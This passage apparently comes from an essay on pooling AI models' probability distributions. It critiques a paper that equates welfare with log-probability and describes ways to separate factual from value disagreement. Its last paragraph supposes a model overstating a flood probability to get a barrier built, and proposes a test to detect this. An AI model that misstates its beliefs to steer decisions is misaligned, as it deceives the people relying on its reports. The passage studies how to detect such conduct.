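*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) does not separate beliefs from values. It treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and defines the agent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. An outcome with a probability of 0.9 is worth −0.11 to the agent, and one with a probability of 0.01 is worth −4.6. The paper defines welfare this way because training a network to predict text maximises the average log-probability it gives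 to the training data.

A group's distribution is a pool of its members' distributions. A member gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow its own. Lee and colleagues call a group unanimously compositional if no member does worse, and strictly so if every member gains. Here is an example with two agents and three outcomes:

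| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Each agent's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's distribution | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 for agent 1 |
| Agent 2's distribution | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.36 for agent 2 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 for both |
| Geometric pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 for both |

Both agents gain under the geometric pool because it moves probability towards the outcome they both favour. They lose under the linear pool because it is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen agent decide. Half the time, agent 1 gets outcomes from agent 2's distribution, which are worth only −0.53 to it on average.

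Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Averaging different distributions always gives one that is more spread out than they are on average, which lowers the members' average welfare. When there are at least three outcomes, a geometric pool can make every member strictly better off, but for some groups no choice of weights does this.

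With only two outcomes, the geometric pool fails as well. Let an agent give "yes" a probability of p, and let the group give it g. The agent's gain is

(g − p) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logarithm is positive if the agent leans towards yes and negative if it leans towards no. So the agent gains only if the group leans further in the same direction than it does. But the geometric pool of two different probabilities always lies between them. If the agents give 0.6 and 0.9, the pool is 0.79, so the first gains and the second loses. If they give 0.3 and 0.8, the pool is 0.57 and both lose. (The multiplicative pool of 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.93, which would benefit both, but Lee and colleagues consider only weights that add up to 1.)

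Equating belief with value makes some sense for a network that has learned only to predict text. The probabilities it assigns to continuations determine what it writes, so a pool that gives a continuation more probability also produces it more often.

This measure makes much less sense for beliefs about the world. A coordinator doesn't make floods more common by giving them a higher probability. The measure also implies that a calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.9 would gain most if the group were certain of it, even though the group would then be overconfident. A doctor who thinks an untreated patient will probably die doesn't prefer that outcome.

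The theory also can't represent the cases that the earlier theorems distinguish. Two agents with the same credences must have the same utilities, so Harsanyi's case of shared beliefs and different values can't arise. If model A considered a flood unlikely and disastrous while B considered it likely and mild, the theory could only describe this as B liking floods more.

Lee and colleagues have one result that keeps belief and welfare separate, and it suggests that the problem with two outcomes comes from equating belief with welfare. Suppose two agents are each 99% sure of a different outcome, and each wants the outcome it considers unlikely. The geometric pool gives both outcomes a probability of 50%, so each agent's preferred outcome rises from 1% to 50%, and both gain. This is a real improvement if the pool controls what happens, but if the pool is only a forecast, the agents have just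 become more optimistic.

### Telling factual from evaluative disagreement

A coordinator has to measure beliefs and values separately before it can pool them separately. It can't do this from the models' choices alone, because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Models A and B both reject the barrier, and so would a third model with a flood probability of 0.3 and damage of 5.

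Mongin discusses a procedure by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind for finding out what someone would prefer if the probabilities had specified values. For the barrier, the coordinator could tell each model to assume a flood probability of 5%, then 10%, and so on, and note the probability at which it starts to recommend building. A would switch at 2/15, or 13%, and B at 2/3, or 67%. Both models are given the same probabilities, so this gap reflects how bad they think a flood would be. The coordinator can then ask for each model's own credence. The dispute is about the chance of a flood if only the credences differ, and about the stakes if only the switching points differ.

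Mongin worries that people may not be able to make sense of preferences based on a probability they don't hold. Language models at least answer questions about such preferences readily, but Li and colleagues' coin experiments and Smolin and Wilder's bets showed that a model's answers can depend on the wording. The coordinator could mistake this effect for a difference in values, so it should describe the same choice in several ways and use only the differences that persist across the wordings.

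A difference in switching points can also come from a factual dispute. Mongin points out that people's judgments of outcomes depend on facts. A hole in the ozone layer seems bad because of the effects scientists expect it to have, and a fortune is worth less to someone who will die tomorrow. Similarly, A might put the damage at 15 because it expects a flood to contaminate the drinking water. The coordinator can check this by specifying whether the water stays clean and asking again. If the switching points converge, the models disagreed about the consequences of a flood and not about how much those consequences matter. Finding out whether any difference in values remains may take several rounds of added detail.

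Values can also affect the stated credences. A model that strongly favors the barrier might overstate the flood probability to get it built. To test for this, the coordinator could ask some copies for the probability as part of a routine weather forecast, and tell others that the town will use their answer to decide about the barrier. Both groups should have the same flood evidence. If the second group consistently gives higher probabilities, its reports aren't purely factual, and pooling them as credences would count the models' values twice.
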